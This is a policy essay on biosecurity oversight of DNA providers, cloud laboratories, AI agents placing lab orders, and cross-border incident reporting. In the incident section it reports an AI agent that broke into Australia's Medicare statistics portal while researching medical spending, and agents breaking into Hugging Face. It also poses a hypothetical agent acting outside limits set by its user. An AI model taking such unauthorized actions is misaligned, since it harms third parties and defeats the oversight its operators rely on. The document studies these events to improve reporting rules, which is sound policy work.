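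Regulators penalize banks for missing a suspicious transaction but seldom for reporting a harmless one, so banks report far more than investigators can examine. Some banks have also closed the accounts of whole groups of customers, such as charities working in conflict zones, because checking them cost more than the accounts earned. DNA providers could easily turn away small laboratories in poor countries for the same reason. To discourage this, regulators could record refusals by country and type of institution and ask providers to explain unusual patterns.

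### False accusations and trade secrets

In the earlier example of a provider with 100,000 orders a year, software flagged about 1,000 harmless orders and 9 or 10 dangerous ones. Suppose customer checks clear 99% of the harmless ones and none of the dangerous ones. About 10 harmless orders would remain, so roughly half the customers reported as unresolved would be innocent. Dangerous orders are probably much rarer in reality, which would make the innocent share higher.

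If one provider wrongly refuses a researcher, she can currently try another. If a shared warning led every provider to refuse her, a single mistake could stop her research. Providers that receive a warning should therefore check the customer more carefully but remain free to accept a good explanation. The warning should include the reason for the refusal, expire after a fixed period and be withdrawn if the customer clears up the problem. These protections would let through some dangerous orders that a strict blacklist would stop, but providers would probably be more willing to issue warnings if a mistake did less harm.

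A right to review conflicts with the secrecy of banking reports, because telling a customer about a report could alert a real suspect. A reasonable compromise is for the provider to tell customers that it has refused the order and how they can challenge the decision, but not whether it has told the authorities.

Companies also worry about revealing their designs. An order may contain an unpublished drug candidate, and even knowing that a company is buying genes from a certain virus could interest its rivals. Providers can usually warn each other without sharing the sequence, giving only the customer's identity and a general reason for the warning. Authorities could ask for the full order if they opened an investigation.

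Without sequences, the network could not recognize orders that look harmless separately but are worrying together. A central service could compare encrypted sequences and reveal only the matches, much as SecureDNA does when it screens orders. Customers would still have to trust whoever ran the service, and foreign companies might be reluctant to trust one run by the American government or its contractors.

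## Checking customers and experiments at cloud laboratories

After clearing the vaccine group's order, the provider in C ships the DNA to the cloud laboratory in D. The laboratory's operator can see the experiment in which the DNA will be used, which the provider could not. But few rules cover what the operator should do with that information. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a research roadmap, says that capable AI models and remotely accessible laboratories together raise dual-use concerns that current biosecurity policy does not address.

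### From account to data

Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025), in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, analyze the use of a cloud laboratory stage by stage. All three work with SIPRI, the peace research institute in Stockholm. A typical project goes like this:

1. The customer opens an account, giving personal details, an affiliation and a way to pay.
2. The customer specifies the experiment in the operator's software, which turns it into a protocol that machines can read: which liquids to mix, how much of each, how long to keep them warm and what to measure.
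3. The customer sends samples, has a supplier send them or uses the laboratory's own stock. Staff prepare the materials and load them into the machines.
4. Scheduling software fits the job around those of other customers.
5. Robots run the protocol and move samples between instruments.
6. The customer receives data, often while the experiment is still running, and can sometimes adjust it. The laboratory may also ship back what it has made.

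Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, runs a cloud laboratory in Boston. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe it in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. Each instrument sits in its own cart with a robotic arm, and a track carries samples between carts. Their samples were generally meant to incubate for 20 hours but sometimes incubated for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. A useful log therefore has to record what the machines did as well as what the customer requested.

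Using a cloud laboratory is harder than the list suggests. Ginkgo and its competitor Emerald Cloud Lab each have their own software for writing protocols, and their staff work with new customers to adapt experiments to the machines. Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year. Customers still need laboratory experience. Brockmann and colleagues, drawing on Arias and Taylor's *Scientific Discovery at the Press of a Button*, point out that remote users may notice mistakes later because they cannot watch an experiment in person.

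### Cloud laboratories and similar businesses

Contract research organizations also run experiments for outside customers, but they rely heavily on skilled human labor, as Freethink's *Cloud labs are the “ghost kitchens” of science* explains. Biofoundries automate only particular steps, and a self-driving laboratory, where an AI model chooses the experiments, may have no outside customers. Brockmann and colleagues note that cloud and self-driving laboratories have no accepted definition, and that some people use the terms interchangeably.

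One company can fit several of these descriptions. Ginkgo, for example, sells access to its cloud laboratory partly through its contract research services. The 2024 American screening framework defined a cloud laboratory as one that is highly automated, has a range of capabilities and lets customers control it remotely through software. A law that used this definition would leave out a contract research firm whose staff did the same experiment by hand. It would be better to regulate the service of running biological experiments for others, and to add requirements for automation only where it makes a difference.

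### How many there are

In a survey of cloud laboratories published in April 2025, RAND identified 15 organizations worldwide, most of which appear to run automated laboratories for internal use. A start-up that wants to hire a general-purpose cloud laboratory has only a handful of choices. The author Rob Reid said on Sam Harris's podcast that there were "dozens, maybe a hundred" cloud laboratories. He may have been using a broader definition, but his figure is a poor guide to how many companies a regulator would have to deal with.

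The market also changes quickly. Strateos, one of the pioneers, let customers use more than 200 instruments in California through a web browser. In 2023 it turned to building laboratories at clients' sites, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Strateos shifts strategy to on-site cloud labs* (2023). It is unclear whether the company still hosts experiments for outsiders. Strateos also ran a remote-controlled laboratory in San Diego for the drug company Eli Lilly. Fierce Biotech reports that Lilly sold most of it to Arctoris, a contract research organization, four years after opening it, and that the robots went to Oxford.

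Other companies have expanded. Emerald set up the first university-based cloud laboratory, at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, and Brockmann and colleagues find that cloud laboratories have also emerged in Britain, China, Canada and Singapore. In March 2026 Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) launched a web service that gives customers access to more than 70 instruments. A customer describes an experiment in ordinary language, and an AI agent quotes a price and assesses whether the machines can do it. Ginkgo is also moving all its research services to the automated laboratory and closing its traditional benches.

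A government could compile a list of its country's cloud laboratories in a few days, but the list would soon go out of date unless operators had to report when they opened, closed, sold or moved a laboratory.

### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

A six-month project by OpenAI and Ginkgo illustrates what an AI model can do with a cloud laboratory and where it still needs people. Smith and colleagues wanted to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells. They used a harmless fluorescent protein that is a standard benchmark.

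In each round, OpenAI's GPT-5 model proposed recipes from a list of available ingredients. Software checked that the laboratory could make them, and robots mixed them in plates of 384 tiny wells. Each plate held 78 recipes, with four copies of each. The laboratory measured how much protein each recipe produced and returned the results to the model, which planned the next round.

| Round | Plates | What people contributed |
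|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | Changed some ingredient solutions so that the machines could dispense them more precisely |
| 2 | 32 | Bought new ingredients that the model had suggested, for use in later rounds |
| 3 | 64 | Improved the DNA template and the cell extract once the round was over |
| 4 | 48 | Gave the model internet access, analysis software, more data and a paper on the previous best recipe |
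| 5 | 62 | Continued with much the same approach |
| 6 | 128 | Wrote criteria for grading the model's reasoning |

The six rounds covered 29,527 recipes on 480 plates. The whole project tested about 36,000 recipes on more than 580 plates, although OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) attributes the larger totals to the six rounds.

The cheapest recipe used $422 of ingredients per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 that Smith and colleagues calculated from another group's published results. Both figures include the cell extract and the DNA but leave out robots and staff. Staff got the $422 result by testing the recipe by hand in small tubes. The same recipe made only about a tenth as much protein in the 384-well plates, so a gram made that way would cost roughly ten times as much.

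The model's share of the saving is unclear. Results improved sharply in the fourth round, when the model was given new tools and the paper on the previous best recipe. But the laboratory had also just improved its DNA template and cell extract, and no human team used the same robots and ingredients for comparison. The model probably contributed something, because before it was given that paper, it had suggested several of the ingredients that made the earlier recipe cheap. It is also uncertain how widely the results apply. Smith and colleagues tried one of their best recipes on twelve other proteins, and only six appeared in amounts visible with a standard laboratory stain.

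Robots did most of the repetitive work, but Ginkgo's staff prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines, and wrote all the programs that controlled the robots.

### What the experiment says about risk

The project shows that a model can usefully search through thousands of variations on a well-defined experiment, but it is much weaker evidence about misuse. The model could change the recipe but not the protein or the type of experiment. The work involved no live viruses, and experts supervised it throughout. Nobody tested whether a novice could have done the same, or whether the laboratory would have refused a dangerous request.

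Smith and colleagues found serious design errors in only two of the 480 plates. In one, the model exceeded the total volume allowed in a well. In the other, a unit conversion error left wells with only two ingredients. Both designs had passed the software check, which the researchers then updated to catch the volume error. A check for misuse would be much harder to write, because a harmful experiment can contain no technical errors.

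In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) makes a similar point about AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Its AI agents turn ordinary-language requests into DNA experiments, and the laboratory simulates the instrument code before running it. People still had to build the laboratory, restock it, deal with equipment failures and interpret some results. Turner quotes James Zou's warning, in a commentary published alongside the research, that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity."

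### What crosses the border

Export controls are the main tool states have used to stop foreign weapons programs from acquiring biological materials and equipment. The Australia Group, which coordinates export lists, has 43 participants, including the EU and all its member states. Its lists cover pathogens and toxins, as well as equipment and related software and technology. Each participant applies the lists through its own law, and the EU has included them in a single regulation on dual-use exports.

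The lists mainly deal with goods and technology that cross a border. A cloud laboratory's foreign customer may send only instructions and receive only data. An export-control officer looking at the vaccine project would have at least five questions to answer:

| Question | Likely answer for the vaccine project |
|---|---|
| Does a listed item cross a border? | Probably, because C ships viral genes to D |
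| Do the instructions or results count as controlled technology? | Probably not, if they qualify as basic research |
| Does online access to the laboratory's software count as an export? | It depends on D's law and on whether the software is listed |
| Do the laboratory's staff give technical assistance? | Possibly, if they help to design the experiment |
| Does anyone know or suspect a weapons purpose? | No |

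Export controls are easiest to apply to physical goods. A listed pathogen or toxin needs a licence whether the customer sends it to the laboratory or the laboratory sends it back. But if the laboratory in D bought the viral genes from a provider in its own country and returned only data, no goods would cross a border. D's domestic rules on pathogens would still apply, but its export authority might never learn about the project.

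Information is harder to classify. The Australia Group defines technology as "specific information necessary for" the development, production or use of a product. The group generally exempts basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. Brockmann and colleagues think most results from a cloud laboratory would be at an early enough stage to fall under the research exemption. But that depends on the case, and the group's participants interpret the exemption differently.

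States also disagree about whether letting a foreign customer use software on a server counts as exporting it. Customers of most cloud laboratories use the software this way, through a browser, and never receive a copy. The Australia Group's lists include software for DNA synthesizers but do not specifically list software for running a cloud laboratory.

The EU's definition of technical assistance covers support for development and testing, as well as "any other technical service", but Brockmann and colleagues find that automated experiments do not fit it easily. They see a stronger case for requiring a licence when employees help a customer design the experiment. An operator could therefore reduce its legal exposure by talking to customers less, although those conversations are one of its best chances to notice a problem.

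Governments can also require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or the authorities have told it, that the item may be for a weapons program. These "catch-all" controls depend on someone having that information, and a start-up with no compliance staff is unlikely to find out for itself. If a case reached court, the laboratory's records could show exactly what the robots did, but in many countries prosecutors would also have to prove that the exporter intended to break the rules.

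### Checking the customer and the protocol

States could give cloud laboratories a common set of duties without first settling what counts as an export. Checking customers' identities is the obvious first duty, and laboratories could adopt much of what DNA providers already do. Cloud laboratories can also afford these checks more easily than DNA providers can. At the $54 an hour used in the trial of AI-assisted customer checks, 20 hours of vetting would cost $1,080, or about 0.4% of a $250,000 contract. The same vetting would be unaffordable for a $150 DNA order, and it would become unaffordable for cloud laboratories too if they started selling small jobs to anyone with a credit card.

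Identity checks are more likely to stop an individual or a small group than a government, which could place an order through a real university. American cloud laboratories told a National Academies workshop in 2024 that working with the authorities had helped them strengthen their vetting. Governments can warn a laboratory about a suspicious institution that looks ordinary in public records.

The operator should also review the whole protocol, because steps that look routine separately may be worrying in combination. *Safe-SDL* (2026) reports that Emerald checks commands against authorized experiment definitions. This helps prevent unauthorized changes, but someone still has to decide which experiments to authorize. Gault (2026), in *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener*, describes a prototype that converts protocols from several formats into a common one, maps how the steps connect and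 flags those that meet set criteria. He built it at a hackathon as a proof of concept, not a tested product.

Even a good program would have limited information. Brockmann and colleagues find few warning signs that a company could look for when a protocol involves no listed pathogen or toxin. Developers of DNA screening have reference sequences to compare orders with, but nobody has an equivalent collection of dangerous experiments, and publishing one would be unwise. Operators will therefore need biologists to judge difficult cases. Turner recommends testing whether a laboratory's screening catches prohibited experiments. Testers could use harmless stand-ins, as they do for DNA orders.

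Reviewing every variation by hand would be impractical. At two minutes each, the 29,527 recipes in the GPT-5 project would have taken almost 1,000 hours. A reviewer could instead approve the purpose, the organisms, the permitted ingredients and their limits once, and software could block any recipe outside that approval. The volume error in that project shows that such software can miss violations, so operators would also need to inspect a sample of completed runs.

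### Materials, approvals and records

A cloud laboratory usually has to rely on the customer's description of a sample. For synthetic DNA, it could ask for proof that the provider screened the order, or screen the sequence itself. For other samples, it could require a transfer document from the institution that supplied them. It could also sequence some samples on arrival, which would catch mislabeled material but add cost and delay. If the laboratory makes DNA as part of an experiment, it should screen that too. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) proposes software that tracks materials through a protocol, detects when the protocol would make new DNA or RNA, and sends it for screening.

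Some work should also need a person's approval before the robots start. The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks questioned whether AutoDNA has enough human oversight. Haibo Chen, one of its creators, replied that AutoDNA would need a dedicated biosecurity plan, with explicit human authorization and a way to monitor and pause experiments. The approval should come from someone with no stake in the sale, such as a biosafety officer. It should be required only for a small class of work, such as experiments with listed pathogens or genes linked to disease, because someone who must approve hundreds of routine runs a day will stop reading them.

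Cloud laboratories already generate detailed records, so keeping them would cost relatively little. States would need to agree on minimum contents and a minimum retention period. If a laboratory in D kept its records for one year and the provider in C kept its records for eight, investigators could have only the provider's records after the first year. The records also contain customers' unpublished results and are attractive to thieves, so a requirement to keep them should come with a requirement to protect them.

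### When an AI agent places the order

AI agents, rather than people, may soon submit many orders. If the vaccine group lets an agent choose follow-up experiments and send them to the laboratory in D, the group leader may not have seen a particular order. The agent's developer, in state B, may not know that the order exists. The agent cannot hold a permit, and a court cannot fine it.

Turner calls for good records of who authorized the work. States could go further and require each account to name a person responsible for the agent's orders. That person would set limits in advance on which organisms and materials the agent could order and how much it could spend. The laboratory would pause any order outside those limits until the person approved it. The log would show the agent's request and the human decision that authorized it. Customers would also have to declare that they were using an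 agent, since the laboratory may not be able to tell from the order.

A named person may approve everything without reading it. The person may also live in another country. If the group leader is in A, D's authorities can close her account but may have no power to penalize her. D could require foreign customers to share responsibility with a local institution, as Chinese law in effect does for riskier biotechnology research, or it could agree with A on who would investigate. A local partner would be easier to hold accountable, but requiring one would make cloud laboratories much less convenient.

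*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that an independent AI overseer should screen the sequences that agents submit to cloud laboratories. It also warns that protecting the laboratories may not be enough if agents can send the same request to unregulated equipment elsewhere. An independent check is sensible, but the overseer could share the weaknesses of the agent it monitors, especially if both run on the same model. The overseer should therefore supplement the responsible person rather than replace them.

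### A consortium, licences or wider export controls

*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* describes a proposal for a security consortium of cloud laboratories, modeled on the gene synthesis industry's self-regulation. States could also license the laboratories or extend export controls to cover remote experiments.

| | Industry consortium | Licensing | Extended export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
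| Reach | Companies that choose to join, in any country | All covered laboratories in one state | Laboratories serving foreign customers |
| Domestic customers | Included | Included | Mostly left out |
| Enforcement | Loss of membership | Inspections, loss of licence | Refused licences, prosecution |
| Time needed | Probably months | New law or regulations | Agreement among participants, then national changes |
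| Main weakness | Companies can stay out or leave | Laboratories can move abroad | Data and services are hard to monitor |

A consortium would be the quickest to set up because so few companies sell general access. According to Brockmann and colleagues, one major cloud laboratory operator and several biofoundries already belong to the IGSC, so the new group could start with people who know its screening protocol. But in a market dominated by, say, five companies, customers would have an obvious alternative if one refused to join. A consortium would also have little influence over laboratories that serve only their owners.

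Licensing would reach every laboratory in a country, including those with only domestic customers. States could require simple registration for ordinary work and a full licence for work with dangerous organisms. They could make following a consortium's protocol a condition of the licence instead of each writing their own. But the sale of Lilly's laboratory shows that an automated facility can move from California to England, and a company facing strict rules in one country might build its next facility elsewhere.

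Extending export controls would use an existing system and could require a government decision before a laboratory served a high-risk customer. The controls would not cover a domestic customer who intended harm. China does not belong to the Australia Group, so a change to the Group's rules would not bind Chinese laboratories. A broad definition could also require licences for thousands of harmless experiments because the customer was abroad.

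Brockmann and colleagues recommend that Australia Group experts discuss how licensing applies to remote software and laboratory services, and that the EU publish guidance with realistic examples. They also want officials to contact cloud laboratories directly, which would help companies comply and make it harder for them to claim later that they did not know the rules. These are modest steps rather than a sweeping new control, but it makes sense to clarify what the existing law covers before extending it.

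Most states would probably do best to combine a consortium protocol that all operators can adopt now with licences for the most sensitive work. Export controls would then mainly apply to shipments of materials and to customers about whom a government has specific information.

### Whether to act now

Skeptics argue that cloud laboratories deserve little attention compared with other biological risks. There are few of them, they are expensive, and new customers have to discuss their experiments with staff, who will ask what the work is for. Robots are most useful for repeating an experiment many times, whereas much of the work that worries biosecurity experts is unusual and small-scale. These skeptics consider contract research organizations a bigger concern because their skilled staff can do such work.

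Brockmann and colleagues are more worried than the skeptics but accept some of these points. They think a cloud laboratory could help with only part of a weapons program, mainly development and testing, and consider it highly unlikely that anyone could use one for military-scale production undetected. They also expect misuse to require scarce materials and practical knowledge that the laboratory does not supply.

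The skeptics are probably right about current risk. But the safeguards they point to are mostly side effects of a young industry's high prices and awkward software, and companies are working to lower the prices and improve the software. Ginkgo's agent already gives a customer an initial assessment and a price without a conversation. If ordering an experiment becomes as easy as ordering DNA, operators will have less time to get to know each customer and less money to check them.

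Standards are also easiest to introduce while there are few companies. Five gene synthesis firms agreed on a screening protocol in 2009, but governments are still trying to extend similar checks to about 200 providers. Cloud laboratories are still designing their account systems and protocol formats, so they could easily add fields for a responsible person, the origin of materials and a biosafety approval. Changing these systems would be much harder after thousands of customers had built their own software around them.

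Rules adopted early can also be bad, particularly when they depend on technology that nobody has tested. Requiring automated screening of every protocol would be premature while the public evidence for it includes work as preliminary as a hackathon prototype. Identity checks, secure records and human approval for work with listed pathogens do not depend on untested technology, and states could apply them to contract research organizations as well.

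## Reporting incidents across borders

Investigators can use a cloud laboratory's logs to find out what went wrong, but only if someone reports the incident. Countries have two separate sets of reporting rules. Reports of laboratory accidents and releases go to health ministries and pathogen regulators, mostly under rules that are decades old. Reports of AI system failures and misuse go to technology or emergency agencies, under laws from 2024 or later. In both cases, an incident is an event that caused or nearly caused harm and that a reporting rule covers. The rules differ widely on how close to harm an event must come to count.

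### Laboratory accidents and releases

The International Health Regulations oblige nearly every government to tell WHO about dangerous outbreaks and releases, whatever their cause. A state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event on its territory if the event meets at least two of four criteria: its effect on public health is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it poses a significant risk of international spread, or it poses a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. A few diseases, such as smallpox, require notification after a single case.

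WHO can also follow up reports from other sources, and the state concerned must give an initial reply within 24 hours. WHO then confidentially gives other governments the information they need to protect themselves. Amendments agreed in 2024 took effect for most members in September 2025. They kept the 24-hour deadline and added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The United States rejected the amendments and left WHO in January 2026, so it is uncertain how much the country will report.

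An accident that exposes one technician, who stays healthy, will rarely produce two yes answers. National schemes cover more of these cases. Under the American rules on select agents, a laboratory that discovers a release that exposed a worker or went beyond primary containment must immediately notify one of two federal agencies and file a written report within seven days. The agencies publish yearly totals, but they have no general duty to tell foreign governments about individual accidents.

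### Failures and misuse of AI systems

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system has led, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

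The EU's voluntary code of practice gives these developers two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

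- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including expert-level help with a biological weapon. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses similar definitions but has a shorter reporting deadline.

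The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, has written a common vocabulary that defines an AI incident as an event that caused actual harm, and an AI hazard as one that could plausibly lead to an incident. Its 2025 common reporting framework is voluntary and has 29 items, seven of which a complete report must include.

| Rule | What counts | Who reports to whom | First deadline | What other states learn |
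|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations, as amended | Events that may become an international health emergency | State to WHO | 24 hours after assessment | What they need to respond, in confidence |
| US select agent rules | Theft, loss or release of a listed agent or toxin | Laboratory to federal agency | Immediately; written report in 7 days | Yearly totals |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious harm; under the code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | Developer to AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days after the developer becomes aware | No general duty to tell states outside the EU |
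| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Developer to state emergency office | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymized yearly summary, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California | Developer to state financial regulator | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | No duty to tell them |
| OECD common framework | AI incidents and hazards | Anyone who adopts it | None | Whatever its users publish |

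The American laboratory rule applies as soon as a worker is exposed, while most of the AI rules apply only once someone has suffered harm. The deadlines also start at different points. If a 72-hour deadline starts when a company decides that an event qualifies, the company can take six weeks to decide and still meet it.

Of these rules, only the International Health Regulations give a foreign government a right to hear about an incident that affects it. This gap affected Australia this year.

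### The Medicare breach

One incident, though not biological, shows how slowly news of an AI failure can reach another country. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by August 12, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The company told the Australian government on September 10, about 12 weeks after the breach, which took place early on June 19 Australian time. The notice went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of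 the breach on September 19.

| Period | Length | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 55 days | Better monitoring of the agent |
| Internal record to email | At least 29 days | A deadline for telling those affected |
| Email to prime minister's office and AI Safety Institute | 9 days | A staffed contact point and a rule on whom it alerts |

If a 72-hour deadline had started on August 12, Australia would have heard by August 15. With a 15-day deadline, it would have heard by August 27. Neither deadline would have shortened the first and longest period, before OpenAI found the breach. OpenAI found it only because it reviewed old training and evaluation runs after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered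 the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

The laws in the table would probably not have helped. Nobody was injured, so the breach does not fit California's definitions, and New York's law was not yet in force. The European code seems aimed mainly at attacks on the model itself. It might still cover this incident as a serious cybersecurity breach, but the report would then have gone to Brussels.

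Kwon said that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts. He concluded that "it is better to inform, even with partial information," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help develop ways for developers and governments to disclose such events.

OpenAI has been less willing to name a deadline for reporting incidents. Singapore's home affairs minister said in October that his and other governments had asked AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. OpenAI's Chris Lehane replied that the company alerts those affected once it is "confident" that it has identified something. According to *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* in The Straits Times, he added that some governments want a deep analysis first and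 others want to know at once. This is difficult for a company that has notified more than 100 organizations worldwide, but a short first notice followed by a fuller report would satisfy both groups.

Australia is considering mandatory incident reporting, which OpenAI supports. *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the government has backed 18 recommendations on AI safety and may introduce legislation in 2027. An Australian law could require foreign developers to notify Australia of incidents, but it would not require them to notify other countries, such as Kenya or Brazil.

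### One accident in the four-country project

Suppose that the Rift Valley fever project is now working with live virus and has all the necessary permits. The laboratory in D is testing whether antibodies block the virus. The group in A uses an AI agent, running on the developer's servers in B, to adjust the protocol between runs. The agent makes a change outside the limits that the group leader set, and the laboratory's software fails to block it. A plate leaks, and a technician comes into contact with the virus.

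In this example, D has a laboratory rule like the American one, and B's developer is subject to both the European and the Californian rules. The outcome depends heavily on whether the technician falls ill.

| Who might be told | Technician stays healthy | Technician becomes seriously ill |
|---|---|---|
| D's laboratory regulator | Yes, immediately | Yes |
| WHO | Probably not | Probably, within 24 hours of D's assessment |
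| Other governments | No | Through WHO, if they need to respond |
| The research group in A | Only if its contract with the laboratory requires it | Same |
| The AI developer in B | Only if the group or the laboratory tells it | Same |
| The EU's AI Office | No | Within 15 days, if the developer learns of the illness and its model's role |
| California's emergency office | No | Possibly, if the developer knows and the event counts as loss of control |
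| The DNA provider in C | No | No |

If the technician stays healthy, only D's laboratory regulator is certain to receive a report. That report will describe the virus leak and the response to it. It may not mention an AI agent, because the form was designed for accidents caused by people and equipment. B's developer has a record of what the agent did but no reason to think that anyone was exposed. If the same agent runs experiments at ten other laboratories, nobody will warn them.

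A serious illness would involve WHO, but WHO asks about disease, so it could learn about the patient while the AI Office learned nothing. The developer's reporting deadline starts only when the developer becomes aware of the incident, and no rule in the example requires D to inform the developer.

The provider in C does not need to know, since the DNA it supplied played no part in the incident. If the cause had been a tube with the wrong contents, the provider would be the first to contact, because its other customers might have received the same material.

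### What aviation does

Civil aviation has long had rules on which countries must be told about an accident, set out in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international flight. The state where an accident happens investigates it and promptly notifies the states where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the state where the airline is based. Each can send a representative to take part in the investigation. The investigators issue a preliminary report within 30 days and aim to publish a final one within 12 months. They must also investigate near-accidents, which the annex calls serious incidents, when larger aircraft are involved.

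In the vaccine project, D is the state where the accident happened, and A is the operator's state. B designed the AI model, and C made the DNA. If D's regulator had a list of these roles, it would know within an hour whom to call.

Annex 13 also makes prevention the sole purpose of an investigation. Police and courts can pursue blame separately. For less serious events, American pilots and other aviation staff can send confidential reports to a program run by NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. Crimes and accidents are excluded.

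The system works less well if the investigating state is itself responsible. Iran's armed forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, and Iran led the investigation. The government denied responsibility for three days, and the flight recorders were not read until July. Canada, which had lost many citizens and residents, dismissed the final report as incomplete. A state investigating an accident at its own military laboratory would have the same conflict of interest.

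Airliner crashes are also easier to notice than incidents in AI or biology. Someone exposed to a pathogen may show no symptoms for days, and OpenAI missed the Medicare breach for weeks.

### What the nuclear industry does

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has separate systems for emergencies and for learning. The Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge the Chernobyl explosion of April 26, 1986, until April 28, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Within five months of the explosion, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state whose accident could release significant radiation across a border to notify the IAEA and potentially affected countries "forthwith."

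Countries share lessons from events at nuclear power stations through the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which the IAEA runs with the OECD's nuclear agency. National coordinators submit analyses of events that others could learn from, including events that harmed nobody. Only participating countries and approved users can read these analyses. The public gets a much simpler account through a severity scale from 0 to 7, on which Chernobyl was rated 7.

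The two-level arrangement is worth copying because engineers can describe a weakness candidly to people who run similar reactors, and the public still learns that something happened and how serious it was. The emergency convention is a weaker model because it covers only accidents that threaten other countries. Such a rule probably wouldn't cover the leak in D, although the cause of that leak could recur anywhere.

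Nuclear incident reporting has fewer participants than biological reporting would. The world has a little over 400 operating power reactors, each with a licence and a regulator. Biological laboratories and AI users are far more numerous, and many have never dealt with a regulator. Other countries could detect radiation from Chernobyl, but they have no comparable way to detect a foreign laboratory leak or a misbehaving AI agent. A biological reporting system would therefore depend more on people choosing to report.

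### A shared report

States could connect laboratory and AI incident reporting without merging their laws. They would need one definition of an incident, one short form and one contact point in each country that serves both the laboratory and the AI regulator.

A workable definition would be: an event in which biological work, or an AI system used in it, caused harm or could plausibly have done so if circumstances had been slightly different. The second half brings in near misses, as the OECD does with hazards. On its own it is too vague, because a nervous laboratory could report every spilled tube. States should add a list of events that always count:

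- Someone is exposed to a dangerous agent, or the agent gets past containment.
- Dangerous material goes missing, or arrives somewhere it should not.
- An AI system takes an unauthorized action that affects materials, equipment or another organization's computers.
- A safeguard fails in a way that could affect other users, such as screening software that misses a known sequence of concern.

Suspicious DNA orders would stay in their own channel, since they concern customers rather than failures.

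The first notice has to be short enough to complete before anyone understands what happened. "Unknown" should be an acceptable answer to every question except the date, the place and a contact person.

| Field | First notice | Later analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Event | When, where, whether it is over | Sequence of events, from laboratory and AI logs |
| Biological material | Name, and whether anyone was exposed | Containment, test results, what happened to the material |
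| AI system | Model, version and operator | What it was allowed to do, what it did, which safeguards failed |
| Other parties | Customer, developer, provider and laboratory, with their countries | What each knew, and when |
| Severity | Actual harm and worst plausible harm | Revised estimate, with reasons |
| Response | Steps taken, help needed | Changes made, advice for others |

Reasonable deadlines could be modeled on the existing rules. The first notice could be due within 24 hours if the danger is continuing and within 72 hours otherwise. These periods should start when an organization has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident, so that it cannot gain time by investigating slowly. A preliminary analysis could follow after 30 days and a full one within a year, as in aviation. Laboratories could send monthly batches of reports on near misses that exposed nobody.

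In the hypothetical accident, the laboratory would report to D's contact point, which would forward the notice to A and B because the form names organizations there. B's contact point would alert the AI developer, which could check within a few days whether its agent had exceeded its limits elsewhere. C would receive the notice only if the material might be at fault.

A developer that finds the problem first should follow the same route, through its own country's contact point, and also tell the affected organization directly. Australia's experience suggests that the contact point needs staff at all hours and should alert every relevant regulator at once. Australian officials treated the Medicare breach as a cybersecurity matter, and nobody told the AI Safety Institute until a minister's office asked about it.

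### Under-reporting, blame and secrecy

A common reporting form does not ensure that laboratories report their incidents. Suppose two countries each have 100 laboratory incidents a year, but laboratories report 80 in the first country and only 20 in the second. The first country appears four times as dangerous because its laboratories report more openly, and its newspapers and trading partners may treat it accordingly. Public comparisons should therefore use the number of serious injuries or confirmed releases, which are harder to hide. A sudden drop in near-miss reports should worry a regulator more than a rise, because it may mean that laboratories have stopped reporting.

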